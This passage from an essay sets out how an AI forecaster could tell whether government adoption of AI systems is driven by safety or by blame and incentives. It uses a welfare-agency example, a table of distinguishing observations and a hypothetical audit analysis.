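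These replies are useful to an AI forecaster. Fiorina's suggestion fits a minister better than it fits voters. Applying the point about changes, a forecaster can ask how the probability would move if the election were a year later, which is easier to answer than what the minister's motives are. Chong's demand for a comparison also applies to the safety-led account, because its supporters can explain any refusal by fear of harm and any adoption by the decider's belief that the system was safe.

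Writing down the motive beforehand helps only if the forecaster also writes down what it predicts. For the welfare agency, a forecaster might write:

- **Motive:** the minister wants savings to announce before the election.
- **Prediction:** if she approves the agent, she will do so at least three months before the vote and start with the type of claim that saves most money.
- **Evidence against:** she chooses a version that saves money only after the election, or delays the agent because a confidential test finds too many wrong refusals.

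The forecaster should score the motive separately from the probability. If the minister approves the agent six months after the election, the agency has still adopted it within two years, but the forecaster's explanation was wrong. The forecaster can then reasonably add a new motive, such as pressure from the finance ministry, but only as a prediction about the next case.

### Observations that separate the two accounts

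To tell the accounts apart, a forecaster needs cases where harm and blame don't change together.

| Observation | Safety-led account expects | Incentive-led account expects |
|---|---|---|
| The decider learns of serious harm for which nobody will get the blame | Adoption slows | Adoption continues |
| A new law makes deciders personally liable, with no new evidence of danger | Little change | Adoption slows |
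| Strong evidence shows the system is safe, but a powerful union still objects | Adoption | Refusal |
| Errors would hurt outsiders as badly as they would hurt customers | Equal caution in both cases | Less caution about outsiders |
| An election approaches and the system stays the same | No change in timing | Approval moves to suit the election |

The first observation is the most informative. It is also the hardest to make, because harm that nobody gets blamed for seldom reaches the newspapers. A researcher would need confidential audits that became available later. Suppose 40 agencies tested their systems privately and 20 found serious errors. If 10 of those 20 paused their systems before anyone outside knew, and only two of the other 20 did, the evidence of harm probably changed decisions by itself. If two in each group paused, it probably didn't.

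Even then, some officials might have paused because they expected the audit to leak. The researcher could check whether agencies whose audits had to be public paused more often than those whose audits could stay secret. A large difference would suggest that officials paused because they feared blame.

The liability test has a similar weakness. A new law can make officials read safety reports that they had ignored, so a pause afterwards might reflect what they learned rather than fear of liability. The test is cleaner if they had already discussed the same reports before the law changed. A conscientious official who also worries about re-election will fit neither column exactly, so the researcher should estimate how strongly decisions respond to harm and to blame instead of expecting one account to match every row.
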